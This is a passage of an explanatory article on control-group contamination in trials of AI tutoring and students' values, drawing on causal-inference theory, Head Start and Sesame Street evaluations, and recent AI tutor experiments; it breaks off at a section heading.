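# Control-group contamination in studies of how AI tutoring affects students' values

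## What a control group shows when students already use AI

Control-group contamination occurs when a treatment, or its effects, reaches an experiment's comparison group. It is an old problem in medical and educational trials, and it now makes it harder to tell whether AI tutors change students' values. An AI tutor here is a chatbot or similar system that a school or study assigns to students to help them learn. Values are lasting views about what is right, important or desirable, which researchers usually measure by survey answers and sometimes by behaviour. Trials of AI tutors have so far concentrated on achievement, so the evidence on how schooling shifts values comes from other kinds of programme.

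A school district might test whether AI tutoring changes students' values by randomly assigning half its classrooms to use an AI tutor. The other classrooms carry on as they would have without the study, a control condition that researchers call business as usual. A year later, every student fills in a survey that asks, for example, whether it is worth working a problem out alone or whether copying a friend's answer is wrong. During that year, though, many students in the control classrooms have also been talking to chatbots at home, about homework and much else. If the two groups give the same answers, officials can't tell whether AI doesn't affect values or whether both groups had already used it a lot.

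### Potential outcomes and their hidden assumptions

Statisticians describe such a trial in a notation that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923. Each student $i$ has two potential outcomes: $Y_i(1)$, the values score the student would report if the classroom got the tutor, and $Y_i(0)$, the score the same student would report if it did not. The effect on that student is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Nobody can observe this effect, because each student is in only one of the two conditions. Random assignment still lets researchers estimate the average effect, since the two groups start out alike apart from chance. Subtracting the control group's mean score from the tutored group's gives the intention-to-treat effect, which compares students by the group they were assigned to, even if some tutored students never opened the tutor or some control students spent every evening with a chatbot.

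The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that the notation rests on two assumptions, which Donald Rubin spelled out in 1980 and together called the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. The first is no interference, which means that a student's outcome depends only on that student's own treatment and doesn't change with the treatments other students receive. David Cox had set the same condition in 1958. The second is that the treatment has no hidden versions, which means that any differences within "tutor" or within "no tutor" don't affect the outcome.

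His 1986 wording, quoted in *Regression and Causality* (2020), requires the outcome under a treatment to be the same no matter what mechanism brought that treatment to the person. This is a strong assumption for studies of values, because a chatbot that a teacher hands out in class comes with the school's approval, which the same chatbot lacks when a student opens it alone at home.

### Crossover, spillover and the teacher

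Suppose a girl in a control classroom uses a chatbot four evenings a week and would do so whichever classrooms got the tutor. This is crossover, a form of contamination in which control students use AI themselves. It does not break the no-interference assumption, because other students' assignments don't affect her score. Her $Y_i(0)$ is the score she reports in a year with her usual chatbot and no classroom tutor. Crossover changes the comparison condition from no AI to students' usual AI use. It becomes a hidden version of the treatment only if the researchers label the control group "no AI" when many of its students use AI.

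Now suppose a tutored friend tells her that the tutor always makes students attempt a problem before it helps, and she comes to believe this is the honest way to work. Her score now depends on her friend's assignment as well as her own. This is spillover, contamination in which one student's outcome depends on the treatment given to others, and it does break the no-interference assumption. $Y_i(0)$ is no longer a single number, because she has one score if her friend's classroom is assigned the tutor and another if it isn't. With twenty other classrooms that may or may not have the tutor, there are $2^{20}$ possible patterns of assignment, about a million, and in principle she has a separate score for each.

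Programme organisers sometimes ask for spillover. In a school handwashing campaign in Bihar, India, they asked treated children to tell at least ten friends or relatives about it. *Effect of a School-Based Hygiene Behavior Change Campaign on Handwashing with Soap* reports that 16% of control children afterwards knew of the campaign and could describe parts of it, possibly for that reason. Children can know about a campaign without washing their hands more, just as a student can repeat what a classmate's AI tutor recommends without accepting it.

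Crossover and spillover can occur together. *Set up and assessment of progression criteria for internal pilots* describes this concern in BRIGHT, a school trial of a toothbrushing lesson and follow-up text messages. The trial's planners worried that control pupils would hear others discussing the messages and look for something similar. Similarly, a control student who starts using a chatbot because her tutored friends praise theirs is using AI herself, but she would not be if her friends had not been assigned tutoring. Whether her use violates the no-interference assumption depends on its cause, so researchers cannot test the assumption with a survey that records only whether control students use chatbots.

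Reviewers often put all of this under one label. *School‐based interventions for reducing disciplinary school exclusion*, a review of programmes meant to keep pupils from being excluded, uses "contamination" for both the accidental delivery of a programme to controls and any influence of the groups on each other's outcomes. It rates 76% of its studies at high risk of contamination, mainly because the same schools hosted both groups. These ratings reflect the opportunity for contamination, so they don't show which kind occurred, if either did.

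Teachers' own use of AI can be part of business as usual or a source of interference. If a control teacher already wrote worksheets with a chatbot before the trial and would continue regardless of it, the worksheets are business as usual, and the students' indirect exposure to AI works like crossover even though they never use a chatbot themselves. If a teacher has one tutored class and one control class and uses the AI tutor's questions or manner of praise in the control class, the control students' outcomes depend on the tutored class's assignment, which is interference. Medical trials have the same problem with clinicians. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* covered 234 articles on mental health trials and found that contamination came mainly from professionals who delivered both treatments and from talk between people in different arms. Only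 23 trials had measured how many controls received the treatment, and the median was 13%.

### Two estimands

An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including the alternative with which researchers compare the treatment. The district's officials could have either of two estimands in mind. The added-tutor effect is the change in students' values when a school adds a classroom tutor in a place where AI is already common. The AI-against-no-AI effect is the change when students who would otherwise have had no AI get it. If spillover is slight, the trial gives a valid estimate of the added-tutor effect. That effect can be close to zero even when the AI-against-no-AI effect is large.

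A tutoring trial from before AI shows that what counts as contamination depends on the choice of comparison. The *Systematic review of educational interventions for looked‐after children and young people* reports that in the evaluation of ESTEP, a US programme for young people in foster care, 12.3% of the control group received the programme itself and 18.9% had school-based tutoring from another provider. The review concludes that contamination undermined the intention-to-treat analysis, which seems too sweeping. The 18.9% do contaminate a comparison of tutoring with no tutoring. But for an agency deciding whether to add ESTEP to the tutoring that young people can already find, they are part of normal conditions, and a control group without them would be misleading.

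The best-documented case is Head Start, the US government's preschool programme for poor families. In 2002 researchers offered places by lottery to some of more than 4,000 applicants. The gains in test scores were modest and faded early, and many scholars and policymakers concluded that the programme did not work. Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, went back to the data and looked at where the control children had been. In the first year 13.6% of the children without an offer had got into Head Start anyway, another 31.5% were in some other preschool, and only 55% were at home. Among the children whom the offer drew into Head Start, 34% would otherwise have attended a competing preschool. The average effect of attending is therefore a mixture:

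$$\text{average effect} = 0.34 \times (\text{effect against other preschools}) + 0.66 \times (\text{effect against home care})$$

The left-hand side was about 0.25 standard deviations in the first year. If Head Start had no effect on children who would otherwise have attended another preschool, its effect relative to home care would have to be about 0.37. The lottery alone can't separate the two terms, so Kline and Walters used a statistical model of how families choose. The model also showed large short-run gains relative to home care and small ones relative to other preschools. These results are for young children's test scores and are not evidence about values, but the same structure applies to AI tutoring studies, with home chatbots in place of the competing preschools.

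Heckman, Hohmann and colleagues (2000), in *Substitution And Dropout Bias In Social Experiments*, concluded from a trial of classroom job training that when a programme does no better than its close substitutes, this does not show that the type of service is useless, although people often read the evidence that way. A district would make the same mistake if it found no difference between its groups and announced that AI does not affect children's values.

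Researchers need not always keep AI out of the control group, because the right comparison depends on the decision the study is meant to inform. Kline and Walters write that "program substitution is not a design flaw of evaluations". They show that a decision about expanding a programme generally calls for a comparison with families' next best alternative, as long as competing programmes have room and the families in the experiment have similar alternatives to those in the wider population. A school board deciding whether to buy an AI tutor needs this comparison. A parent deciding whether to keep a child away from chatbots altogether, or a legislator considering a ban, needs to know the effect of AI compared with no AI. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* describes a similar case in medicine, where health economists who want to compare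 a new treatment with its complete unavailability have to factor out the control patients who obtained it.

An added-tutor estimate can also go out of date, since it depends on what else was available at the time of the trial. Older studies of Head Start mostly compared it with home care and found bigger effects than the lottery study did. Kline and Walters suggest that the spread of other preschools may explain part of the gap. Similarly, an unchanged AI tutor could show a smaller effect in each successive trial.

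This makes it important to record what the control group did. The Head Start researchers recorded where each child enrolled but not which preschools had a place for the child. *Identification with Latent Choice Sets* (Kamat, 2017) estimates ranges for the program's effect without that information. For three-year-olds, access to Head Start raised scores by between 0.17 and 0.89 standard deviations when no other preschool was available, and by between 0 and 0.43 when one was. These ranges are wide and overlap. A district that surveys students' values carefully but never asks about chatbot use at home should expect similarly imprecise results.

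### The arithmetic of dilution

Put each student's contact with AI on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full exposure), and let $\beta$ be the shift in the values score that full exposure produces. Suppose the response is linear, so that every extra tenth of exposure moves the score by the same amount. If average exposure is $e_T$ in the tutored group and $e_C$ in the control group, then

$$\text{expected difference} = \beta\,(e_T - e_C)$$

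The term in brackets is the exposure contrast, the difference in actual AI exposure between the groups. If $\beta$ is 0.20 standard deviations and exposure is 0.9 among tutored students and 0.6 among controls, the expected difference is $0.20 \times 0.3 = 0.06$ standard deviations. Keogh-Brown, Bachmann and colleagues (2007) reason similarly in *Contamination in trials of educational interventions*, saying that a control group with half its members contaminated should show about half the effect. They add that controls tend to get a smaller dose of a complex programme, because it is hard to pass on in full. This is less reassuring for chatbots, since a student may have a more capable one at home than the school provides.

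The sample a trial needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it has to detect. A trial with a contrast of 0.3 needs $1/0.3^2$, or about 11, times as many students as one with a full contrast, from 0 to 1. With the usual targets (an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level) and students randomised individually, a trial needs about 390 students per group to detect a difference of 0.20 and about 4,360 to detect a difference of 0.06. Randomising classrooms raises both figures, because students in the same room resemble each other. *Contamination in trials* (Torgerson, 2001), a paper for medical researchers, reports that 30% contamination raises the required sample from 116 to 236, an increase close to the factor of $1/0.7^2$ that the formula gives.

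Torgerson often advised accepting some contamination and recruiting more people. At a contrast of 0.3, this takes many more students, who make the estimate of 0.06 more precise but don't move it toward 0.20. To recover 0.20, researchers have to divide the observed difference by the exposure contrast ($0.06/0.3$), which is similar to the adjustment Keogh-Brown and colleagues recommend when researchers have measured the contamination. The division also makes the margin of error more than three times as large. It assumes that the tutor affects values only through the amount of AI exposure, and that the students whose exposure the trial changed respond like everyone else. The second assumption failed in Head Start, where the children least likely to enrol gained the most.

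Linearity is the weakest of these assumptions. A chatbot may influence a student's views on effort or honesty in the first few weeks and change them little after that. The table shows results for four response curves, each with the same 0.20 difference between full exposure and none. The calculations assume that every student has the group's average exposure, 0.9 or 0.6.

| Response to exposure $e$ | Expected difference | Difference divided by 0.3 | Sample needed, relative to a full contrast |
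|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: $0.20e$ | 0.06 | 0.20 | 11 times |
| Levelling off: $0.20(2e - e^2)$ | 0.03 | 0.10 | 44 times |
| Linear up to $e = 0.5$, then flat | 0 | 0 | no sample is large enough |
| Accelerating: $0.20e^2$ | 0.09 | 0.30 | 5 times |

When the response levels off as exposure increases, rescaling recovers only half the true effect. If the response is flat beyond half exposure, the groups don't differ, so rescaling can't recover any of the effect. If the response accelerates, rescaling overestimates the effect.

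How exposure is spread across students matters as much as the shape of the curve. An average of 0.6 could mean that every control student uses AI at a moderate rate, or that six in ten use it fully and the rest never do. If exposure is all-or-nothing in both groups, the expected difference is 0.06 under every curve in the table, because the curves differ only at intermediate levels of exposure, which no student has. So researchers need to know the distribution of home use in each group as well as its mean.

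### Contamination that pushes the other way

Keogh-Brown and colleagues describe contamination as a bias towards zero, which is a fair default for a health lesson that leaks to a few controls. This default fails when the trial changes what people do outside it. Tutored students may have had enough of chatbots by the end of the school day and use them less at home. If that brings their total exposure down to 0.5 while controls stay at 0.6, the expected difference under the linear assumption is $-0.02$, and an influence that raises the score appears to lower it. Jonathan Morduch, Shamika Ravi and Jonathan Bauchet found a comparable substitution in an anti-poverty trial in South India, which they summarise in NYU DRI's *Our Research*, an index of development studies. Households given the means to start a new livelihood gave up wage work to pursue it, and the trial showed no statistically significant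 lasting net effect on income or consumption. A very similar programme made a large difference elsewhere in South Asia, where the available wage work was less attractive.

Substitution can also inflate an estimate if the classroom tutor and the home chatbot have opposite effects. Suppose the tutor directly raises the value that students place on effort by 0.10, and full use of a home chatbot that hands over answers lowers it by 0.20. If tutored students cut their home use from 0.6 to 0.2 and controls stay at 0.6, the difference between the groups is $0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.18$, nearly twice the tutor's direct effect. The 0.18 is correct as an estimate of the added-tutor effect, because a school that buys the tutor also gets the drop in home use, but it is far too high as an estimate of the direct effect.

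Control students may also react to being left out. Keogh-Brown and colleagues note that people who wanted a treatment and did not get it may change their behaviour or how they report outcomes. This can affect a values survey more than an arithmetic test, because a resentful student can easily give a lower rating to "my school treats people fairly". If the tutor raises scores by 0.05 and disappointment lowers the controls' scores by 0.05, the trial measures an effect of 0.10. This is spillover, since the controls are disappointed only when other students get the tutor. Once the district puts a tutor in every classroom, no student is left out, and half of the measured effect disappears.

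## Sesame Street, 1970–71: a treatment the control group could watch at home

*Sesame Street* first aired in the United States on 10 November 1969. The Children's Television Workshop made it to prepare preschool children, especially poor children, for school. The Workshop hired the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a testing organisation in Princeton, New Jersey, to find out whether children learned from it. ETS soon found that much of its control group was watching the programme at home, the same problem that chatbots now cause in studies of AI tutoring.

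The programme also had social aims, but ETS tested a narrow set of early academic skills, such as recognising letters, so its results are not evidence about values. In *Measuring and debating effectiveness*, a history of the programme's early research, Buckingham notes that Loretta Long reviewed the studies in a 1973 doctoral thesis and could offer only anecdotes and viewers' letters about racial tolerance and children's self-esteem.

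*The First Year of Sesame Street* (Ball and Bogatz, 1970) reported on three- to five-year-olds in Boston, Durham in North Carolina, Phoenix, suburban Philadelphia and north-eastern California. Some were at home during the day and others were in preschool classrooms. ETS tested 1,124 children at the start and 943 of them again at the end, a loss of 16%. By Buckingham's count, 731 of the 943 came from disadvantaged backgrounds.

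ETS could not stop families from watching a public broadcast, so it randomised encouragement. It urged one group of parents, but not the other, to tune in and get their children to watch. This is an encouragement design, an experiment that randomises encouragement to use something rather than the use itself. The encouraged children also got more attention from the researchers. Ball and Bogatz write that ETS observers spent half an hour a week with those who were at home.

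Many of the children who were not encouraged to watch watched anyway. *Regression and Other Stories* (Gelman, Hill and Vehtari, 2020), which uses data from the study in an example, puts regular viewing at about 90% among encouraged children and 55% among the rest. The book defines "regular" broadly. ETS recorded four levels of viewing, from "rarely" to more than five times a week, and the book counts every child above the lowest level, including those who watched once or twice a week.

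Kearney and Levine (2016), in *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, conclude that the first-year design failed because so many children in both groups watched. This seems too strong given the textbook's figures. Encouragement still turned about 35 in every 100 children from rare viewers into regular ones, a difference large enough to support a rough estimate.

### Sorting children by how much they watched

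ETS also compared children by how much they had watched. Those who watched most appeared to learn most, and disadvantaged children who were frequent viewers gained more than advantaged children who watched less. Time's *Television* column reported that the programme had earned "straight A's".

Comparing children by how much they watched loses the protection of randomisation. ETS chose at random which families to encourage, but the families decided how often their children watched, and families who choose to watch often may differ in other ways that help a child learn. Suppose the programme taught nothing. In half the homes, a parent practises letters with the child most evenings, and the child gains 10 points over the season. In the other half, nobody does, and the child gains 4. If 80% of children in the first group and 40% in the second watch often, frequent viewers gain 8 points on average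 and the others gain 5.5, so the programme appears to add 2.5 points.

Testing children at the start does not remove this error, because in the example children from the two kinds of home learn at different rates, whatever their starting scores. Sorting children by how much they watch also puts more of the encouraged children among the frequent viewers, so any effect of the encouragement itself looks like an effect of the programme.

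ETS found that children learned best what the programme showed most often. This finding is harder to explain by home background, and it suggests that they did learn from watching. Even so, a programme for preschoolers is likely to repeat the letters and numbers that parents also practise most.

### Supplying the signal to one group

For the second-year study, which Ball and Bogatz reported in *The Second Year of Sesame Street* (1971), ETS looked for places where poor families could not easily receive the programme. Most of the stations that showed it used UHF, the channels above 13. UHF signals did not travel as far as VHF signals, and in 1969 only 54% of households with a television had a set that could receive UHF.

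Kearney and Levine describe the two sites. In Los Angeles, only a UHF channel showed *Sesame Street*, so ETS gave converters to a randomly chosen group of families. In Winston-Salem, North Carolina, reception was poor and cable television was just arriving, but few poor families could afford it, so ETS gave one group cable. ETS also encouraged the children in the families given converters or cable to watch the show.

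On the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, a standard test of word knowledge, the supplied and encouraged children gained 1.7 points over the year and the control children lost 3.7. The test compares children with others their age, so a falling score can mean slower progress rather than lost vocabulary. The difference of 5.4 points is 0.36 standard deviations, which Kearney and Levine equate to roughly an extra year of learning. They point out that this result comes from a few hundred children in two cities.

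This design limited crossover from the start. Control families had little chance to watch, so there was no need to sort children by viewing afterwards, although a child could still have seen the programme at a neighbour's house. The result is close to a comparison of the programme with no programme, which the first-year control group could not provide. But the families studied were poor and lived in places with bad reception, and ETS supplied the signal and the encouragement together, so the 5.4 points reflect the combined effect of both.

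A chatbot version of this trial would need a region where few students have a device or an internet connection at home. Researchers would supply both to a random half of the students. The trial would then come close to measuring the effect of AI compared with no AI, but a first phone or laptop could change a teenager's values even without a chatbot.

### Was it the programme or the encouragement?

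In *Sesame Street Revisited* (1975), the psychologist Thomas Cook and colleagues reanalysed the ETS data to try to separate the effect of viewing from the effect of encouragement. According to Buckingham's summary, children who watched without encouragement gained only in letter recognition, number recognition and "relation skills", and even these gains were small or statistically insignificant. Cook's group argued that when researchers visit a family and urge it to watch, parents can take the visit as a sign that academic skills matter. According to Education Week (1995), the reanalysis suggested that some of the gains came from strong encouragement by the children's mothers.

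The reanalysis compared heavy and light viewers among children whom ETS did not encourage to watch. Their families alone decided how much they watched, so this comparison has the same selection problem as the ETS one. If heavy viewers mostly came from homes that helped them learn, the reanalysis would have overstated the programme's effect, and the true gains would be even smaller than the small ones it found. It would have understated the effect if tired or busy parents used the television to keep children occupied.

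Cook's group also argued that advantaged children were more likely to watch and so to gain, and that the programme was probably widening achievement gaps in the skills it taught well. Ball and Bogatz disputed many of the technical points in an appendix to the book and said that closing the gap had never been a goal of *Sesame Street*. Buckingham finds this implausible, since the Workshop had named the goal in many documents and claimed success at it in 1970. The argument about goals does not affect whether viewing or encouragement produced the gains.

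AI tutoring trials can run into the same dispute. If staff visit the tutored classrooms, train the teachers and remind students to log in, the trial measures the combined effect of the tutor and the staff's attention. A school that later buys only the software may see a smaller effect.

### Dividing by the exposure contrast

There is a way to estimate the effect of viewing while leaving the randomised groups intact. Gelman and colleagues apply it to the first-year data in three steps. They compare the letter-recognition scores of all the encouraged children with those of all the others, whatever either group watched, and get an intention-to-treat effect of 2.9 points. They then compare the shares who watched regularly and get an exposure contrast of 0.36 before rounding. The last step is to divide:

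$$\text{effect of watching} = \frac{\text{intention-to-treat effect}}{\text{exposure contrast}} = \frac{2.9}{0.36} \approx 8 \text{ points}$$

The same division corrects for dilution when everyone responds alike. The encouragement estimator doesn't require this, but its estimate applies only to some of the children. Sorting the children by what they would do under each assignment shows which ones.

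| Type of child | Watches if encouraged? | Watches if not encouraged? | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complier | Yes | No | 35% |
| Always-taker | Yes | Yes | 55% |
| Never-taker | No | No | 10% |
| Defier | No | Yes | Assumed to be 0 |

If there are no defiers, the 55% who watched without encouragement are always-takers, the 10% who did not watch despite encouragement are never-takers, and the remaining 35% are compliers. Encouragement doesn't change whether always-takers and never-takers watch. If it also has no other effect on them, the whole 2.9-point intention-to-treat effect must come from the compliers. Dividing that effect by the compliers' share gives the average effect on compliers.

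Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with 20 hypothetical children. Eight are compliers, who gain 8.5 points on average from watching, and the other twelve gain nothing from encouragement. The intention-to-treat effect is $8.5 \times 8/20 = 3.4$ points, and dividing that by the share of compliers, 0.4, gives 8.5 again.

Researchers call the result the complier average causal effect. Economists call it a local average treatment effect, which Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist introduced in 1994, more than twenty years after the ETS reports. Economists call the randomised encouragement an instrument because it changes viewing without depending on the family's circumstances. The estimate does not apply to the 55% who would have watched anyway, known as always-takers. Nobody can identify individual compliers, because an encouraged child who watches may be a complier or an always-taker.

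The estimate of 8 points is also imprecise. The textbook's regression estimate is 7.8 points with a standard error of about 4.9, although this simple standard error is not quite correct, according to the textbook. These figures are compatible with no effect. Gelman and colleagues prefer to adjust for each child's site, setting and starting score, partly because starting scores predict final scores well.

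### The assumptions behind the division

The method assumes that encouragement affects children only by changing whether they watch, an assumption statisticians call the exclusion restriction. The argument that Cook's group made about encouragement directly challenges it. Suppose encouragement prompted parents to practise letters, and this added one point to every encouraged child's score, whether or not the child watched. Then only 1.9 of the 2.9 points came through viewing, and the effect of watching is $1.9/0.36$, or about 5.3 points, not 8. Dividing by 0.36 turns a bias of one point into an error of almost 3. If encouragement alone had added 2.9 points, watching would have had no effect.

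Gelman and colleagues give another example, in which careful parents who do not allow television respond to the encouragement by buying educational materials or reading to their children more. Their children's scores rise even though the children are never-takers. But Cook's group found that disadvantaged parents whom ETS had encouraged spent less time reading with their children.

Treating viewing as all or nothing can also make the estimate too high. A child who would watch once a week without encouragement, and five times a week with it, counts as an always-taker. The formula sets the effect of encouragement on this child to zero, so any extra learning is attributed to the compliers. A study would have the same problem if it asked students only whether they use a chatbot, and the invitation mostly led existing users to use it more.

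The method also assumes monotonicity, which means there are no "defiers", people who would watch only if they were not encouraged to. This is easy to accept for preschoolers watching television, but harder for teenagers using chatbots, some of whom may stop using one because a teacher recommends it.

### The same method when most students already use chatbots

Suppose a district invites a random half of its students to use a chatbot for schoolwork. By the end of the year, 95% of the invited students use one, and so do 85% of the rest. The invited group scores 0.02 standard deviations higher on a values survey. The exposure contrast is 0.10, so the estimated effect on compliers is $0.02/0.10 = 0.20$ standard deviations.

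The standard error also grows tenfold. With 1,000 students in each group, randomised individually, the difference of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.045. After the division, the standard error is 0.45 and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.7 to 1.1, which includes very large effects in either direction and no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference of 0.02, the district would need about 39,000 students in each group.

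More students would narrow the interval but would not correct a bias. If the invitation itself shifts answers by 0.01, because students take it as a sign that the school approves of AI, dividing by the contrast of 0.10 turns that shift into 0.10, half of the estimated effect. Defiers also bias the estimate more when the contrast is small. A contrast of 0.10 could come from 15% compliers and 5% defiers. If using a chatbot raises the compliers' scores by 0.20 and the defiers' by 0.40, the invited group's average rises by $0.15 \times 0.20 - 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.01$. Dividing that by the contrast gives 0.10, which is half the effect on compliers and a quarter of the effect on defiers.

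If the assumptions hold, the result applies only to the one student in ten who uses a chatbot when invited and not otherwise. Some of these students may have strict parents, and others may not have their own device. Some may have avoided chatbots because they thought using AI was cheating, until the school invited them to use one. This last group is a particular problem for a study of values, because their existing values helped determine whether they were compliers. Their response to a chatbot may not predict the response of the 85% who needed no invitation.

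Gelman and colleagues recommend reporting both the intention-to-treat effect and the complier effect. They add that the intention-to-treat effect predicts the result of a real policy only if the same share of people take up the offer as in the study.

As chatbot use becomes universal, there are fewer compliers, the students who use a chatbot only if invited. If use is 99% among invited students and 98% among the rest, dividing by the one-point difference multiplies the standard error by a hundred. If everyone in both groups uses a chatbot, the difference is zero and the method can't estimate an effect. Researchers can measure hours of use rather than whether students use a chatbot at all, provided that the invitation changes the hours. They can also pay or ask some people to abstain, which widens the difference in use between the groups.

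### Spillovers, and comparing whole areas

The encouragement estimator also relies on the no-interference assumption, and spillovers can bias its estimate in either direction. Suppose the invitation has no direct effect and using a chatbot moves compliers by 0.20, so the true difference between the groups is 0.02. If invited students sit next to uninvited ones and talk about what they have learned, the uninvited group's average might rise by 0.01. The measured difference then falls to 0.01 and the estimate to 0.10. If the district instead invites whole classrooms, the talk stays mostly among invited students. If it raises their average by 0.01, the difference becomes 0.03 and the estimate 0.30. In that case the invitation affects always-takers and never-takers through their classmates, even though it doesn't change whether they use a chatbot themselves.

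If some uninvited students take up chatbots because of their invited friends, the contrast in the denominator is wrong as well.

Comparing whole areas avoids some of this contamination, because effects that pass between neighbours become part of the result. Kearney and Levine compared counties with better and worse television reception. When *Sesame Street* began, about two-thirds of the US population lived where they could receive it, depending on the distance to the transmitter and whether the local station used UHF or VHF. The study tested whether children aged six or under in 1969 did better, relative to children already too old to benefit, in counties with good reception. The older children show how the counties differed before the programme existed, much as earlier cohorts do in a staggered national introduction.

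In Kearney and Levine's 2016 draft, the exposed children in areas with better reception were 14% more likely to be in the right school grade for their age. The effect was largest for boys, for Black children and in disadvantaged areas. The draft found no statistically significant effect on how far the children went in school or on their later employment and pay. The published version, *Early Childhood Education by Television* (2019), again reports better school performance, particularly for boys, and calls the long-term estimates "generally imprecise".

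These results measure the effect of making the programme available, whether or not a child watched. To estimate the effect of watching, a researcher would have to divide them by the difference in viewing between areas and assume again that no child is affected by what others watch. The comparison also requires that, without *Sesame Street*, younger and older children would have differed by the same amount in counties with good and bad reception. A similar study of chatbots would need areas where access differs for a similarly technical reason. If chatbots arrived first in places where families were already becoming richer or changing their views about school, the effects of those changes would be wrongly attributed to AI.

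## AI tutoring trials and home chatbot use

In the first *Sesame Street* study, about 55% of the children who had not been encouraged to watch the programme watched it anyway. Chatbots now have a similar reach among American teenagers. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that 64% of the 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 surveyed in autumn 2025 said they used chatbots. In a trial that gives some of these students an AI tutor, most of the control group already uses chatbots.

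### How much students use chatbots

A student who "uses chatbots" may have tried one twice or may talk to one every evening. In the Pew survey, about three in ten teenagers used a chatbot daily. More than half (54%) had used one for help with schoolwork: 10% for all or most of it, 21% for some of it, and 23% for a little. Asking control students only whether they had ever used a chatbot for homework would put all three groups in the same category.

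Fewer teenagers in the same survey had used chatbots in personal ways, with 16% having used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a report by the American charity Common Sense Media, gave much higher figures for "AI companions", meaning digital friends or characters. It found that 72% of teenagers had tried one and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Much of the gap may be because Pew asked what teenagers do with chatbots, while Common Sense asked about a kind of product. Researchers running a trial of values need to ask about personal conversations separately, since a talk about whether to forgive a friend probably bears more on values than help with an equation.

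The Pew figures do not separate use at home from use at school. They also average over groups of students who use chatbots at different rates. Scientific American, citing Pew's data, reports that Black and Hispanic teenagers were slightly more likely than white teenagers to use chatbots every day. The same tutor may therefore add less to students' AI exposure in one school than in another.

PISA 2025, the latest round of the OECD's tests of 15-year-olds, is the largest source for comparing countries. It tested more than 760,000 students in 91 countries, according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026). The chapter on school life in its results covers students' use of AI for schoolwork. OECD (2026) says students tended to do less well when their use of AI and digital tools became excessive. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect struggling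 students turning to AI more. Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* reports that the OECD counts Türkiye among the countries where students use AI intensively outside school, mainly to have topics explained and homework solved.

Surveys like these can't show whether chatbots change what students value. In the Pew survey, 59% of all teenagers thought students at their school regularly used AI to cheat, compared with 76% of those who had used chatbots for schoolwork. Using a chatbot may make cheating look normal, but teenagers who think everyone cheats may also be more willing to use one, or users may know more about what their classmates do.

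### Four trials and their control groups

Researchers who test AI tutors have dealt with students' use of AI outside the study in very different ways. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested two GPT-4 tutors in mathematics classes at a Turkish high school. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) allowed some undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont to use AI for an assignment and forbade others to. For *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025) replaced English homework at an Italian technical institute with GPT-4 conversations. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI tutoring platform Medly with 13-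 to 15-year-olds in England who were revising for GCSE science.

| Trial | Students | Time with the assigned AI | Control group | Result on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | 839 in the main sample | Part of each of four 90-minute sessions | Same exercises with books and notes, no devices | Exam marks 17% lower with a plain chatbot; no clear difference with a tutor that gave hints |
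| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Up to 35 minutes | Same task, AI forbidden | 0.28 standard deviations higher that day, 0.21 a week later |
| Vanzo and colleagues | 76 | Homework over eight weeks | Usual homework; ChatGPT not forbidden | No loss overall, and a larger gain in one group |
| Harrison and colleagues | 929 at the start, 644 at the end | About 30 minutes a week for four weeks | 30 minutes of revision a week with anything but Medly | 0.33 standard deviations higher |

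### Keeping AI out of the session

Bastani and colleagues put the size of the Turkish trial at "nearly a thousand" students in the abstract. In the working paper, they count 943 who completed a survey, 839 of them in ordinary classes. They leave honours students out of the main analysis because the school fills ordinary classes at random but not honours classes. The researchers assigned each of about fifty classes as a whole to a plain chatbot called GPT Base, a more guarded version called GPT Tutor, or no AI.

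Control students had no devices, so it was nearly impossible for them to use the AI during the sessions. Laptops in the other classes opened straight onto the tutor, and a teacher and a staff member made sure that students stayed on it. In five class sessions, however, students assigned to the AI worked without it because the laptops were late, the software failed or the teacher did not realise that the class was in the AI group. Bastani and colleagues still counted these students as treated, and leaving them out barely changed the results.

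Supervision stopped at the end of each session. The researchers collected survey answers, marks and students' messages to the assigned tutors, but these do not show what students asked ChatGPT at home. The survey did ask about earlier exposure to generative AI, and the researchers planned to compare students with more and less of it. They dropped the comparison because students filled in the survey at different times during the term, some after they had already used the tutor in class. A question about prior use helps little unless students answer it before the trial begins.

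In one check, the researchers adjusted for all the survey answers, including prior exposure to ChatGPT. The estimated drop in exam scores from GPT Base then shrank from 0.054 to 0.041 of full marks. The check doesn't isolate the role of home use, since it adds many variables at once, from parents' education to private tutoring. Some answers about exposure may also reflect the trial itself.

Contractor and Reyes controlled their session even more tightly. Students put their phones away and worked at assigned computers while two proctors in each lab watched for forbidden tools. Almost no control students used AI, while about 70% of the students allowed to use it did. The exposure contrast, calculated from logs of the accounts the researchers supplied, was 0.66. But more than 80% of students at the college already used AI, so the trial compared AI with no AI for only one assignment, among students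 who had it for the rest of the week.

A week later the students took an unannounced test without AI. Only 5% said they had looked up more about their topic in between, with no significant difference between the groups, and none said they had studied it. These self-reports are believable because the topics were blockchain, carbon capture and gene editing, and an ordinary week of chatbot use teaches most students little about those. The lasting gain is less certain than the immediate one. Contractor and Reyes put it at 5.1 percentage points in the July version of the paper, but at 3.9 in the October revision, with a p-value of 0.068.

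### Leaving home use alone

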